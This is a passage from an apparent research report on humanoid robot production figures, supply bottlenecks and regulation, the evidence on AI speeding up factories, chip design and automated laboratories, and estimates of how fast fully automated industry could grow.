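The market research firm Omdia counted just over 13,000 humanoid robots shipped in 2025 (Chan, 2026, *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year*). Two Chinese companies, AgiBot and Unitree, each shipped more than 5,000. Another firm, Smart Analytics Global, estimates that 19,100 shipped in the first half of 2026, up from about 5,100 in the first half of 2025 (TechNode, 2026). Chinese companies made over 97% of them, and Chinese customers accounted for more than 85% of demand (TechRepublic, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*).

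Other counts differ widely. For 2025, IDC (2026) counts more than 18,000 and the federation about 7,000. The federation counts only robots taller than 140 centimetres that their makers intend for professional work other than research and entertainment. This excludes some of the best-selling models, such as Unitree's G1, which is about 130 centimetres tall. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint Research (2026) counts more than 22,000. Its total differs from Smart Analytics Global's mainly because it has higher figures for AgiBot and Unitree. A Chinese industry report claims that China alone shipped over 40,000 in those months, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *2026 World Robot Conference Concludes* (2026). That figure may include small, cheap machines that the other counts leave out.

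The disagreement about what the robots do matters more. Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial uses at more than 70% of shipments in the first half of 2026. Counterpoint puts entertainment, performance, data production and research at more than 60%, followed by service and guidance at 19%, manufacturing at 13%, and warehousing and logistics at 5%. Both firms can be right only if about a third of all shipments fall in Counterpoint's first group and also count as industrial or commercial.

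That is quite possible. A company that rents out a robot to dance at a shopping centre is using it commercially, and AgiBot's small X2 is popular with such companies. A robot that spends its days moving boxes in a training centre, to produce data for AI models, could count as industrial even though the boxes don't need to be moved. Counterpoint's categories are more useful for judging how much physical work humanoids do. They imply that about 4,000 humanoids went into manufacturing and logistics worldwide in six months. Factories probably installed about 300,000 ordinary industrial robots in the same period.

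Even these 4,000 may not all be doing useful work. Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, said many of the humanoids sold in 2025 went to research institutions or to companies collecting data, according to The Business Times' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026). Carmakers, among the keenest early customers, were usually testing fewer than ten per plant.

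### Announcements and deliveries

Companies plan to make far more robots than they have delivered. In October 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company had begun "early production" of its Optimus humanoid in Fremont, California, and had installed most of a line that could make a million a year. A million a year is about 77 times Omdia's worldwide count for 2025. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that Musk expected the line to take at least a year to reach full speed and customers to receive their first robots in 2027.

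Tesla has missed targets for Optimus before. In March 2025, Musk hoped to make about 5,000 of the robots that year, but Omdia estimates that Tesla shipped a few hundred or fewer. Shipment figures may leave out robots that Tesla kept for its own use, but probably not thousands of them.

Customers have been more cautious. The logistics company GXO and the robot maker Apptronik plan to put up to 1,000 humanoids in warehouses over four years, but only if the robots meet agreed targets for productivity and safety in trials that begin in 2027 (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026). An average of at most 250 robots a year would seriously test the technology but barely affect the world total.

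The British company Humanoid has a similar agreement with Schaeffler, a German maker of industrial parts. It covers an estimated 1,000 to 2,000 robots by 2032, starting at two German sites between December 2026 and June 2027, according to TimesLIVE's *Humanoid to deploy up to 2,000 robots at Schaeffler plants*. Under a separate five-year deal, Schaeffler will supply Humanoid with at least a million actuators for robot joints. If each robot needs 25, that is enough for 40,000 robots, 20 times the upper estimate for Schaeffler, so Humanoid would have to find other customers for the rest.

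Some manufacturers say they can make more robots than they have orders for. Matrix Robotics in Shanghai told Chan that it could deliver 5,000 humanoids in 2026, but it had about 1,000 orders and had made only a few hundred. China had more than 140 humanoid makers in 2025, and the Chinese government warned publicly of a bubble. Smart Analytics Global expects more companies to merge or fail from 2027, especially those that expanded before they had proven demand.

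### How many doublings to 10 million a year?

Smart Analytics Global expects shipments to approach 60,000 for the whole of 2026. Growing from there to 10 million a year would take

log₂(10,000,000 ÷ 60,000) ≈ 7.4 doublings.

If production doubled every 12 months, it would reach 10 million a year in about 7.4 years. In the year to the first half of 2026, shipments grew 3.7-fold, doubling roughly every 6.3 months. At that pace, production would reach the same level in 3.9 years, around the end of 2030. But industrial robot arms have recently doubled only about every eight years, and at that pace reaching 10 million a year would take 60 years.

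Forecasters expect growth to slow. Smart Analytics Global predicts 500,000 humanoids in 2030, an average increase of about 70% a year. At that rate, going from 60,000 to 10 million would take almost ten years. Bank of America's forecast is higher, at 90,000 in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030, according to Fortune (2026). The bank's 2026 figure already looks high, because shipments in the second half of the year would have to be at least three times those in the first.

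These forecasts could easily be too high or too low. In January 2026, the bank Morgan Stanley expected China to ship 14,000 humanoids that year. It doubled the figure to 28,000, then raised it to 50,000 in June, according to Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* (2026). The bank is unlikely to be accurate about 2030 if it had to more than triple its forecast for the current year.

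Early growth rates seldom last, partly because a small industry can double by opening one more factory, while each later doubling requires as much new capacity as all the existing factories combined. The first buyers can also run out. A university laboratory or a dance troupe may want several humanoids but not hundreds, so further growth requires customers who want the robots for their labour. These customers will compare the price with a worker's wages or the price of an ordinary robot arm, and they will care how often the robot fails.

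Denain and Rivière therefore call the present growth of humanoids "probably anomalous". They consider the trend in four-legged robots, whose numbers doubled about every ten months from 2022 to 2025, more reliable. These robots already have paying customers in inspection and security. However, if humanoids became good at ordinary manual jobs, demand could jump far above what you would expect from current sales, and growth would be limited by how fast companies could make them.

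### Which parts would run out first?

A humanoid's joints are the hardest part to supply. The actuator in each one usually combines an electric motor, a sensor that measures the joint's position, and a reducer, which is a set of gears that trades speed for turning force. For example, a motor spinning at 3,000 revolutions per minute through a 100-to-1 reducer turns the joint at 30 revolutions per minute, with almost 100 times the turning force if friction is low. The gears have to fit precisely, because any looseness at the shoulder becomes a much larger error at the hand.

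Denain and Rivière divided the world's yearly output of each part by the number needed for a fairly basic humanoid robot. For example, manufacturers make about 3 million planetary reducers a year and each robot needs six, so current output would be enough for about 500,000 robots.

| Part | Humanoids a year that current output could supply |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers, for joints that carry heavy loads | 500,000 |
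| Cycloidal reducers, often for elbows | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers, for tight spaces such as wrists | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors; high-resolution position sensors | 1,250,000 for each |
| Planetary roller screws, which turn rotation into a straight push | 1,500,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

The calculation assumes that humanoid makers could buy the world's entire supply of these parts, which other industries also need. But public data are scarce, and actual output may be higher than the researchers estimate. The limits also depend on the robot's design. Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, according to Denain and Rivière, and if the industry copied that design, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more. Even if Optimus were as simple as the robot in the table, Tesla's line alone would need about twice the world's present output of planetary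 reducers to run at full speed. Musk has said that almost all of Optimus's parts are new and have no existing supply chain.

Manufacturers can expand production of reducers much more easily than production of advanced chips, because making reducers does not require clean rooms or the same extreme precision. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 under current plans.

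Batteries are not a serious limit on robot production. Ten million robots with 2-kilowatt-hour batteries would need 20 million kilowatt-hours, or 1% of the world's yearly battery production. The total weight of material is also modest. Ten million humanoids at 70 kilograms each would weigh about as much as half a million cars, and the world makes roughly 90 million cars a year.

Magnets are a more political problem, because compact motors need strong ones made with rare-earth metals, and China makes about nine-tenths of them. If each robot contained 3 kilograms of magnets, building 10 million robots a year would take 30,000 tonnes, a noticeable but manageable share of a world output of more than 200,000 tonnes. But China can withhold them. In April 2025, it began requiring export licences for some rare earths and magnets, and Musk said this had affected Optimus.

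Robots also need chips for perception, decisions and motor control, as the World Economic Forum's *Humanoid robots offer both disruption and promise. Here’s why* (2025) points out. Ten million robots a year would need far fewer advanced chips than the billion or more smartphones sold annually. But robot makers would still compete with AI data centres for capacity at the same chip factories, which take years to build. Running AI models in the cloud would reduce the computing power robots need on board but increase the load on data centres.

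### What a sudden surge in demand could do

Epoch AI estimates that reducer makers could support production of 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand suddenly became enormous and the makers expanded output 10- to 30-fold. Taking factories into account as well, Denain and Rivière call 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030 "clearly achievable" and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would require unusually good luck and probably robots with simple hands. All these figures assume the surge in demand begins at the end of 2027.

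Companies would spend much of the first year building factories. Tesla's Shanghai car plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic in China when money is no obstacle. In most Western countries, a new plant takes two years or more, though refitting an existing car factory can take as little as six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them. That workforce is small for the output, so hiring enough people would probably be easier than getting enough reducers.

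The Second World War is the usual example of how quickly factories can change what they make. American carmakers stopped producing civilian cars in February 1942 and turned to aircraft, tanks and engines. Denain and Rivière compare how fast output grew before and after several such shocks. A figure of 2.8 means each year's output was 2.8 times that of the year before.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after |
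|---|---|---|
| American fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1.0 | 4.65 |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1.0 | 1.7 |

Humanoid robot shipments are already growing faster than American fighter production did during World War II, but from a base of thousands of machines, many of which do little useful work. The wartime cases are more relevant to later growth, because they show that a large industry can keep multiplying its output for several years. They also show that reaching high output can take years. Ford broke ground on its bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan, in April 1941 and did not reach one aircraft an hour until 1944. Synthetic rubber took four years to become an industry, despite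 generous government funding.

Wartime production is only a loose guide to a robot boom. A wartime government can order a company to stop making cars, but a robot maker in peacetime has to outbid car buyers for the company's capacity. On the other hand, robots that could replace much of the world's manual labour might be so profitable that investors would spend more than any war ministry. Converting car plants would also help more with assembly than with parts, since a car factory lacks the machines to make millions of precision reducers.

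Even making 10 million robots a year would take time to change the world's workforce. If each robot lasted five years, the number in use would level off at 50 million, or about one for every seven people who now work in manufacturing. Denain and Rivière assume that people run the expansion. They largely leave out robots that build more robots, which could make later growth much faster.

### Safety and trade rules

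Regulation could also slow deployment, especially outside China. The federation's report on service robots lists safety standards among the main obstacles to wider use of humanoids. Existing standards for industrial robots suit machines that become safe when somebody cuts the power, but a two-legged robot without power falls over and could land on someone nearby. In 2025, the International Organization for Standardization began work on ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that have to balance actively. Until there is an accepted standard, the simplest way to use such a robot is behind a barrier, which removes much of the reason for giving it a human shape.

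The European Union's new Machinery Regulation is due to apply from 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to protect safety-related controls against tampering, including tampering through software. It also requires an independent body to assess safety systems that use machine learning and can change their own behaviour. That assessment could delay a robot that relies on a learned model to avoid hitting people. A manufacturer could sometimes avoid it by giving the robot a separate, conventional safety system that stops the robot when anyone comes too close.

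American rules restrict some robots based on where they are made. On 28 July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 2026) added foreign-made mobile robots, including humanoids and four-legged machines, to a list of equipment it considers a threat to national security. New models on this list generally cannot get the approval they need for import or sale. The restriction does not apply to models the FCC had already approved, robots people had already bought, or use by the federal government, according to Quartz (2026). Fixed industrial arms are also exempt, the law firm Pillsbury notes.

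The rule affects more than Chinese companies. Conventus Law says a robot counts as foreign unless it qualifies as domestic under the Buy American rules, which generally depend on where a product is made and the domestic share of its parts' cost. An American company that assembled humanoids in Texas from Chinese joints might have trouble qualifying. A defence bill that the House of Representatives passed in July would stop the Pentagon from buying humanoids from foreign adversaries, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026).

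One of the FCC's reasons is the risk that somebody could control connected robots remotely, which is similar to RAND's concern about hostile software updates. Buying from American manufacturers reduces the risk that a foreign government will use the manufacturer's access to the robots, but an intruder could still break into the manufacturer's update system. The restrictions will probably do little to slow world production, because Chinese customers buy most of the humanoids that Chinese companies make.

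## Is AI speeding up factories, engineering and experiments today?

AI can increase industrial output without new robots. Software can help existing plants produce more, and it can make product design and experiments faster. This fifth channel, speeding up industry, has had mixed results so far.

### Running an existing plant better

Most AI in factories makes predictions. For example, one model may check photographs of finished parts for defects, while another monitors a motor's vibration for signs that it is about to fail. A plant loses less output by replacing the motor during a planned stop than by letting it break down unexpectedly. But the gain is limited by how much time the plant loses to breakdowns. If breakdowns stop a plant for 10% of its working hours, halving them raises output by 5.6%, and eliminating them raises it by 11%. To raise output further, the plant needs faster machines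 or more of them.

The best measurements come from the US Census Bureau. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft, links a mandatory survey of factories to official records of their output, staff and equipment. Only 22.8% of the roughly 28,500 factories surveyed used any AI in 2021, according to *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The survey predates ChatGPT, so the results concern older tools such as machine vision.

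Plants that used more AI were slightly less productive at first. The researchers combined each plant's answers into an index of AI use. A one-standard-deviation increase in the index, roughly a typical difference between plants, was associated with 1.33% less output from the same labour, equipment and other inputs. In a separate dataset of about 55,000 firms, comparisons of each firm with itself in 2012 and 2017 showed a loss of around 2%.

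A third method put the productivity loss at 44%. It used the fact that plants whose managers reported a lack of AI expertise adopted less AI. This comparison isolates the effect of AI only if such expertise affects productivity in no other way, which nobody can fully test. The estimate also applies only to plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on having the expertise, about 3% of the sample. It implies a loss of about $11 million per plant, roughly the average plant's profit. The smaller estimates are probably a better guide to an ordinary factory.

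McElheran and colleagues found possible reasons for the losses at plants that adopted AI. These plants accumulated more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. The older ones also dropped useful management routines, such as having front-line workers review performance figures, and this may explain about half of their losses.

Among firms that used AI in 2017, sales, employment and output per worker grew faster over the next four years. Among younger plants, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with about 2% more growth in output per worker. These figures leave out firms that closed, so they overstate AI's benefits if adopting it drove some firms out of business. The data also don't show when, or whether, the typical adopter recovered its early losses.

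### Factories without production workers

Some factories run with almost nobody on the production line, but most of the famous examples rely little on modern AI. Since 2001, the Japanese robot maker Fanuc has had a plant that can reportedly make robots unattended for up to 30 days. People still have to supply materials, maintain the machines and remove the finished robots.

Accounts of automated factories can understate how much people do. The New York Times reported in 2012 that Philips' shaver factory in Drachten, in the Netherlands, had several dozen workers per shift, about a tenth as many as a sister plant in China. A popular account of the factory describes 128 robot arms and only nine people, who check quality at the end of the line. The robots saved a lot of labour, but they did a standardised job that engineers had set up for them. A new shaver would need new tooling and programming,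 and people would have to do most of that work.

A plant that can run for thirty days without staff is also far from independent. It can use stored parts and recently serviced machines for a month, but to run for years it would need automated suppliers and repairs too.

### Designing a chip in hours

AI can speed up engineering by proposing designs, or by predicting a design's performance without running a slow simulation. The most closely examined case is chip layout. Before a factory can make a chip, engineers must decide where to put the chip's large blocks, such as memory. A poor arrangement needs longer wires, which can slow the chip and increase its power use.

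In 2021, Google researchers claimed in Nature that their AI system could produce, in under six hours, a chip layout that matched or beat human work. The system, later named AlphaChip, places blocks one at a time on a grid. A formula then scores the layout on wire length, density and congestion, and the system learns by trial and error to get better scores. The formula stands in for the finished chip's speed, power use and area, which take much longer to work out.

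Independent tests have not supported the claim. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023, since revised) compared AlphaChip with human experts and with simulated annealing. Annealing is a decades-old method that makes random changes to a layout, keeps the improvements and sometimes accepts a worse layout to avoid getting stuck. Both the experts and annealing did better than the latest AlphaChip and used far less computing power.

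Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, who helped create AlphaChip, defended it in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024). They objected that an earlier version of the comparison had used too little computing power and outdated chip technology, and had not pre-trained the system. Cheng and colleagues then ran new tests with Google's pre-trained model and more recent chip technology. They used about ten times as many parallel jobs to collect training data, and twice as many rounds of training as Google's instructions suggested, but AlphaChip still lost.

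This answers most of the objections, although the researchers deliberately left out a newer version that combines AlphaChip with another technique. Google could do more to settle the matter. It had not released all the data and code by November 2025, and it did not provide any benchmark results when Communications of the ACM asked for them.

The problem may extend beyond one system. *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested six AI methods on 20 circuits and found the final chip designs unsatisfactory. Methods that scored well on shortcut measures often did not do as well on the finished design.

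Companies do use these tools. Google has used AlphaChip layouts in several generations of its own AI chips, and Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* quotes the chip company MediaTek as saying the approach makes its design work more efficient. This is reasonable evidence that the method is usable, but not that chips reach customers sooner, because testing and manufacturing would still take months even if a perfect layout took only six hours.

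### How a laboratory closes the loop

In an automated laboratory, software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out, so no one has to talk a novice through unfamiliar handwork. In 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported one of the largest trials so far. They used GPT-5 to look for a cheaper way to do cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with machinery extracted from cells.

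1. GPT-5 proposed a batch of chemical mixtures, based on its general knowledge and any earlier results.
2. A checking program rejected designs that the laboratory could not carry out, for instance because they used an unavailable ingredient.
3. Robots dispensed the ingredients into plates with 384 tiny wells.
4. The plates usually spent 20 hours at 30°C. An instrument then measured how brightly each well glowed, which showed how much of the fluorescent test protein it contained.
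5. GPT-5 received the measurements, looked for patterns and designed the next batch.

Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that the laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures over six months. The cheapest mixture made protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous best of $698. Its ingredients cost about 23% less per litre, and each litre produced 27% more protein.

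It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from GPT-5. The biggest jump followed the third round, when the researchers gave the model internet access, data analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record. At the same time, they improved the DNA and cell extract used in every mixture. They also took the $698 figure from the earlier paper instead of remaking that mixture in their own laboratory. The researchers didn't test a human team or a conventional search program with the same robots and ingredients, so the trial doesn't show how much better GPT-5 was than either.

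Ginkgo's staff also wrote the robots' protocols, bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested, and changed some stock solutions because early results varied too much. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the work needed human oversight and that the savings apply to one protein in one system. When Smith and colleagues tried one of their best mixtures on twelve other proteins, a standard test detected only six.

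Still, the trial is good evidence that a general language model can run a long series of valid experiments. Only two of the 480 plates in the six main rounds had fundamental design errors. The last three rounds took two months, or about 20 days each, although a plate needed less than a day to incubate. More equipment and less preparation between rounds could therefore speed up the work before the chemistry becomes the limit.

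### Forty-one new materials, or none

Fast automated experiments are much less useful if the results are misread. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) described A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California. Models trained on published recipes chose the ingredients and temperatures. Robots mixed the powders, heated them in furnaces and measured the products with X-rays, and software assessed whether the intended material had formed. If the yield was too low, another program suggested a new recipe. The original paper claimed that A-Lab made 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

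In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the claimed materials were new. The predictions were based on orderly crystals, with each element in its own set of positions, but in real crystals two elements often share positions at random. About two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted materials. The ordered and disordered versions sometimes look the same in X-ray data, and the automated analysis did not do enough to rule out known materials.

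Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, replied that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, not to match the best human analysis, according to Chemistry World. In a later *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say "novel" meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They confirmed 36 successes and called four inconclusive. The correction does not contradict much of the chemists' case, because the corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success.

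A-Lab did show that robots can make many intended compounds quickly. It tried 353 recipes, about 21 a day. But published recipes led to 30 of the 36 successes, and changing recipes after failed attempts added only six. Slow reactions were the most common problem, affecting 11 of the 17 materials A-Lab could not make. People made two of these by regrinding the powders and heating them to higher temperatures, steps that A-Lab's software could not yet choose.

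### Which delays remain

Better planning removes delays caused by poor decisions, such as repeating a useless experiment, ordering the wrong part or leaving a machine idle, but many physical and legal delays remain.

| Delay | What better planning can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete curing | Use precast parts or a faster-setting mix | Hours to weeks for concrete poured on site |
| Cell growth | Run many cultures at once | The growth time of each culture |
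| Shipping | Order earlier or choose a closer supplier | The journey |
| Permits | Submit a complete application | Official review, public comment and possible lawsuits |
| Equipment orders | Order early or redesign around available parts | The manufacturer's queue |

Suppose a factory takes 6 months to design and 16 months to get permits and build. It also needs a large transformer, which arrives 24 months after it is ordered. Connecting everything then takes 2 more months. If the company orders the transformer when the design is finished, the project takes 6 + 24 + 2 = 32 months. AI that designed the factory ten times faster would cut this by 17%, to 26.6 months. Ordering a standard transformer on the first day would cut it to 26 months without any AI.

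Colossus, a data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, shows how fast a real project can go when money is plentiful.

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Work begins inside a disused appliance factory |
| September 2024 | Musk announces that 100,000 AI chips are online, after 122 days |
| November 2024 | The regional power authority approves 150 megawatts of grid power |
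| May 2025 | A new substation begins supplying that power |
| July 2025 | The local health department grants a permit for 15 gas turbines |

Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which supplied the chips, said a project like this would normally take about four years. xAI saved time by using an existing building and bringing in mobile gas turbines, neither of which required AI. The turbines ran for months before the permit arrived and led to a long dispute with residents over air pollution. The permanent power supply took about a year, three times as long as installing the computers. An AI planner might find similar shortcuts more often, but somebody would still have to supply the turbines, and officials would still have to tolerate them.

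### Is manufacturing as a whole accelerating?

There is no good evidence that AI had sped up manufacturing in general by late 2026. In the United States, factory output in 2025 was still below its 2007 peak, and output per hour had grown little since about 2010. The number of industrial robots worldwide is growing steadily rather than explosively.

Early gains from AI could easily be too small to see in national statistics. Suppose plants producing a quarter of a sector's output use AI to raise their productivity by an extra 0.5% a year. The sector's productivity growth would rise by only about 0.13 percentage points, while ordinary swings in demand can change it by more than a point from one year to the next. Early losses at other plants would make the gain even harder to see.

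Total output could also overstate how much AI is speeding up factories. The boom in data centres creates orders for chips, cables and cooling equipment, which can raise factory output even if AI isn't making factories more productive. A clearer sign of acceleration would be several years of faster growth in output per hour across industries that sell little to data centres, such as food, furniture and chemicals.

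## How fast could industry grow if machines did all the work?

AI has so far made some factory and laboratory work faster, but people still build the factories, repair the machines and bring in the materials. The industrial explosion is the hypothesis that automated industry would build more of itself and so grow far faster than any economy has. An economy that grows 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. In both estimates examined here, automated industry doubles roughly every year. At that rate, output would grow about a thousandfold in a decade if nothing slowed it.

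### Why growth would compound

Both estimates assume that machines can replace all human labour in production. AGI could by definition do the work of engineers and managers, but replacing miners, builders, machinists and repair crews would take robots or other machines.

A workshop with ten lathes and ten machinists gains little from ten more lathes, because nobody is free to run them. Damon Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that this shortage of workers is the main reason growth is slow today. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If the workshop could also buy machines to do the machinists' work, doubling everything in it would double its output without any new inventions, and the extra output could pay for the next doubling.

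### Three stages

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, divides the process into three stages. First, AI systems direct human workers. Then robots and other machines replace the workers. Finally, extremely small machines (nanotechnology) build things faster than large machines can. Davidson and Hadshar call the note rough and say they are less confident than usual in its methods.

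In the first stage, workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that an AI system could watch them and advise them as they worked. AI could also reorganise whole plants and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three gains:

2 (better workers) × 3 (better-run firms) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12,

which they round to about tenfold. The first figure comes from studies in which a firm's best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as its average ones. The second reflects the gap between top firms and average firms. The third assumes that many office workers would move to manual jobs once AI had taken over their old ones. The version of the note posted on a forum, *The industrial explosion*, says this could happen within a few years.

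Tenfold is probably too high. The best firms presumably do well partly because they employ the best workers, so multiplying the first two gains counts some of the same advantage twice. Official American figures also show a smaller gap between factories: a plant at the 90th percentile produces about 50% more than the average plant from the same labour, equipment and materials. And twice as many workers would need more tools and machines, or night shifts on the existing ones. The best direct evidence so far is Census Bureau research on factories, which found that plants became slightly less productive at first after adopting AI, though that was before AI systems could supervise anyone.

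In the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar expect machines in many factories to make parts for other machines. These machines can reproduce only as a group, so the stage does not require a robot that can copy itself.

### Two estimates of the robot doubling time

The robot doubling time is the time it takes for the number of robots and similar machines to double. Davidson and Hadshar say the most recent doubling took six years. They use two methods to estimate how short the doubling time could be if AI could control machines as well as people control their bodies and no other technology improved.

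The first way is to compare the value of factories with the value of what they make. American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The note prints billions, but trillions must be meant, since American manufacturing's yearly value added is well over $2 trillion.) If all that value went into new factories and machines, replacing the original stock would take

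5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years.

This estimate treats the time to pay back the capital as the doubling time, but new factories would start contributing before the two years were up, which shortens the doubling time to about 1.4 years. If a tenth of the capital wore out each year, the doubling time would be 1.8 years.

Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two-year estimate. Two things could make it too low: complex factories often take more than a year to build, and the calculation leaves out wages, which are very roughly half the cost of making physical capital. But automated factories could run day and night, and better management by AI might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Their final estimate is a doubling time of about a year or less.

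The second estimate asks how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot working day and night would do three times as much, and with excellent direction perhaps twice as much again, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in

100,000 ÷ 240,000 ≈ 0.42 years, or five months.

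Davidson and Hadshar consider this too fast, mainly because of the factories. A robot's price today includes only a small part of its factory's cost, because the owner can spread that cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, the factories would have to double too, and the factory part of each robot's price would be about ten times higher. Doubling in five months would also mean building factories in weeks. These problems become manageable at a doubling time of around two years, so Davidson and Hadshar raise the estimate to one to two years. They then lower it to about one, because AI could replace the engineers and managers whose pay may make up half the cost of a robot.

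This estimate depends heavily on how well the robot works. The humanoids at the Chinese car-parts maker ZhaoFeng reportedly take about 2.5 times as long per part as a skilled worker. At that speed, a robot running day and night would do the work of 1.2 people and earn $48,000 a year. It would pay back $100,000 in just over two years, before any of the corrections. Davidson and Hadshar give the first estimate more weight.

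### The growth rate of a whole economy

A factory also needs steel, electricity and roads, and the industries that supply them would have to double too. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, includes them by using input-output tables, which are official accounts of what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. Binder says the projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

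The output of each industry can go to other industries as an ingredient, replace equipment that has worn out, add to the stock of equipment, or go to households. If every industry grows at the same rate g, and imports and exports are left out, this gives

x = Ax + Dx + gKx + c.

Here x is the list of yearly outputs, one for each industry. A contains the ingredients needed per dollar of output, D the replacements for worn-out equipment, and K the equipment and buildings needed per dollar of yearly output. The last term, c, is household consumption. Setting c to zero means the economy reinvests everything.

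An invented economy with two industries shows how to find g. Its only equipment is machinery, a tenth of which wears out each year.

| | Machinery industry | Materials industry |
|---|---|---|
| Materials used per $1 of output | $0.40 | $0.20 |
| Machines needed per $1 of yearly output | $1 | $2 |

Suppose the economy makes $100 of machinery a year. That uses $40 of materials, and the materials industry consumes a fifth of its own output, so it has to produce $50. The two industries together need 100 × 1 + 50 × 2 = $200 of machines. Wear takes $20 of the year's new machinery, and the remaining $80 adds to the stock. The growth rate is therefore

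80 ÷ 200 = 0.40 a year,

and the economy doubles in ln 2 ÷ 0.40 ≈ 1.7 years.

The stock of machines grows by 40% a year only if it is split between the two industries in the right proportion. With $140 of machines in the machinery industry and $60 in the materials industry, the economy would produce only $30 of materials. The materials industry would use $6 of that itself, leaving $24, which is enough to make only $60 of machinery. After subtracting $20 for wear, the stock would grow by 20% a year.

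The von Neumann growth rate, named after the mathematician John von Neumann, is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. With c set to zero, the equation becomes (I − A − D)x = gKx, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. Here g is called an eigenvalue, and the matching list of outputs x is called an eigenvector. Only one solution has a positive output in every industry. In the example, that solution is g = 0.40, with two dollars of machinery for every dollar of materials.

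Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) solves this equation for 398 American industries. It uses the 2017 tables and official records of how much equipment each industry has, how fast that equipment wears out and how many hours plants run. Each row of the table includes the costs in the rows above it.

| Cost added | Growth rate (a year) | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| None: labour is free | 0.85 | 0.8 |
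| Robots and computing to replace workers | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| More expensive mining and energy | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| Some output goes to households | 0.32 | 2.2 |

All these figures assume that plants run around the clock, stopping only for maintenance. At today's working hours, the first figure would be 0.61 and the last 0.23. Binder finds comparable rates in other countries. Using coarser data, he gets 0.54 for the United States, 0.39 for Germany, 0.50 for Japan and 0.68 for France. He could not find reliable data for China.

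### How much each cost matters

Binder assumes that replacing workers costs little. A $30,000 robot body replaces about four full-time workers, because it can work around the clock, and a $425,000 share of a data centre replaces about 130. The data-centre figure depends on how much computing it takes to match a human brain, and plausible estimates of that span a factor of 10,000. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46, which still means doubling in a year and a half.

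In the fastest-growing economy, robots would make up only 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%. Construction would account for about 20%, up from 5% today, and machinery for 17%, up from 1%. An industrial explosion would therefore consist mostly of buildings, metal and machine tools.

Few of the machines would need to look like people. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised the idea of nanotechnology, argues that advanced factories would not use humanoids, because purpose-built machines can do each step better. Binder largely agrees, as do Davidson and Hadshar, but they use humanoids in their estimates because a human-shaped machine can in principle take over existing jobs, which gives a cautious upper limit on cost. Binder points out that a robot does not need to grip a drill when engineers can mount the drill on its arm. The number of humanoids is therefore a poor measure of how close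 an industrial explosion is.

Scarcer metals would not slow growth much. As the best ores ran out, miners would need more equipment to extract each tonne, but mining is a small part of the economy. Binder estimates that this would reduce the growth rate by about 0.02. Oil is a bigger problem, because building an economy four times the size of today's would use up most of the remaining oil. There is plenty of coal, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

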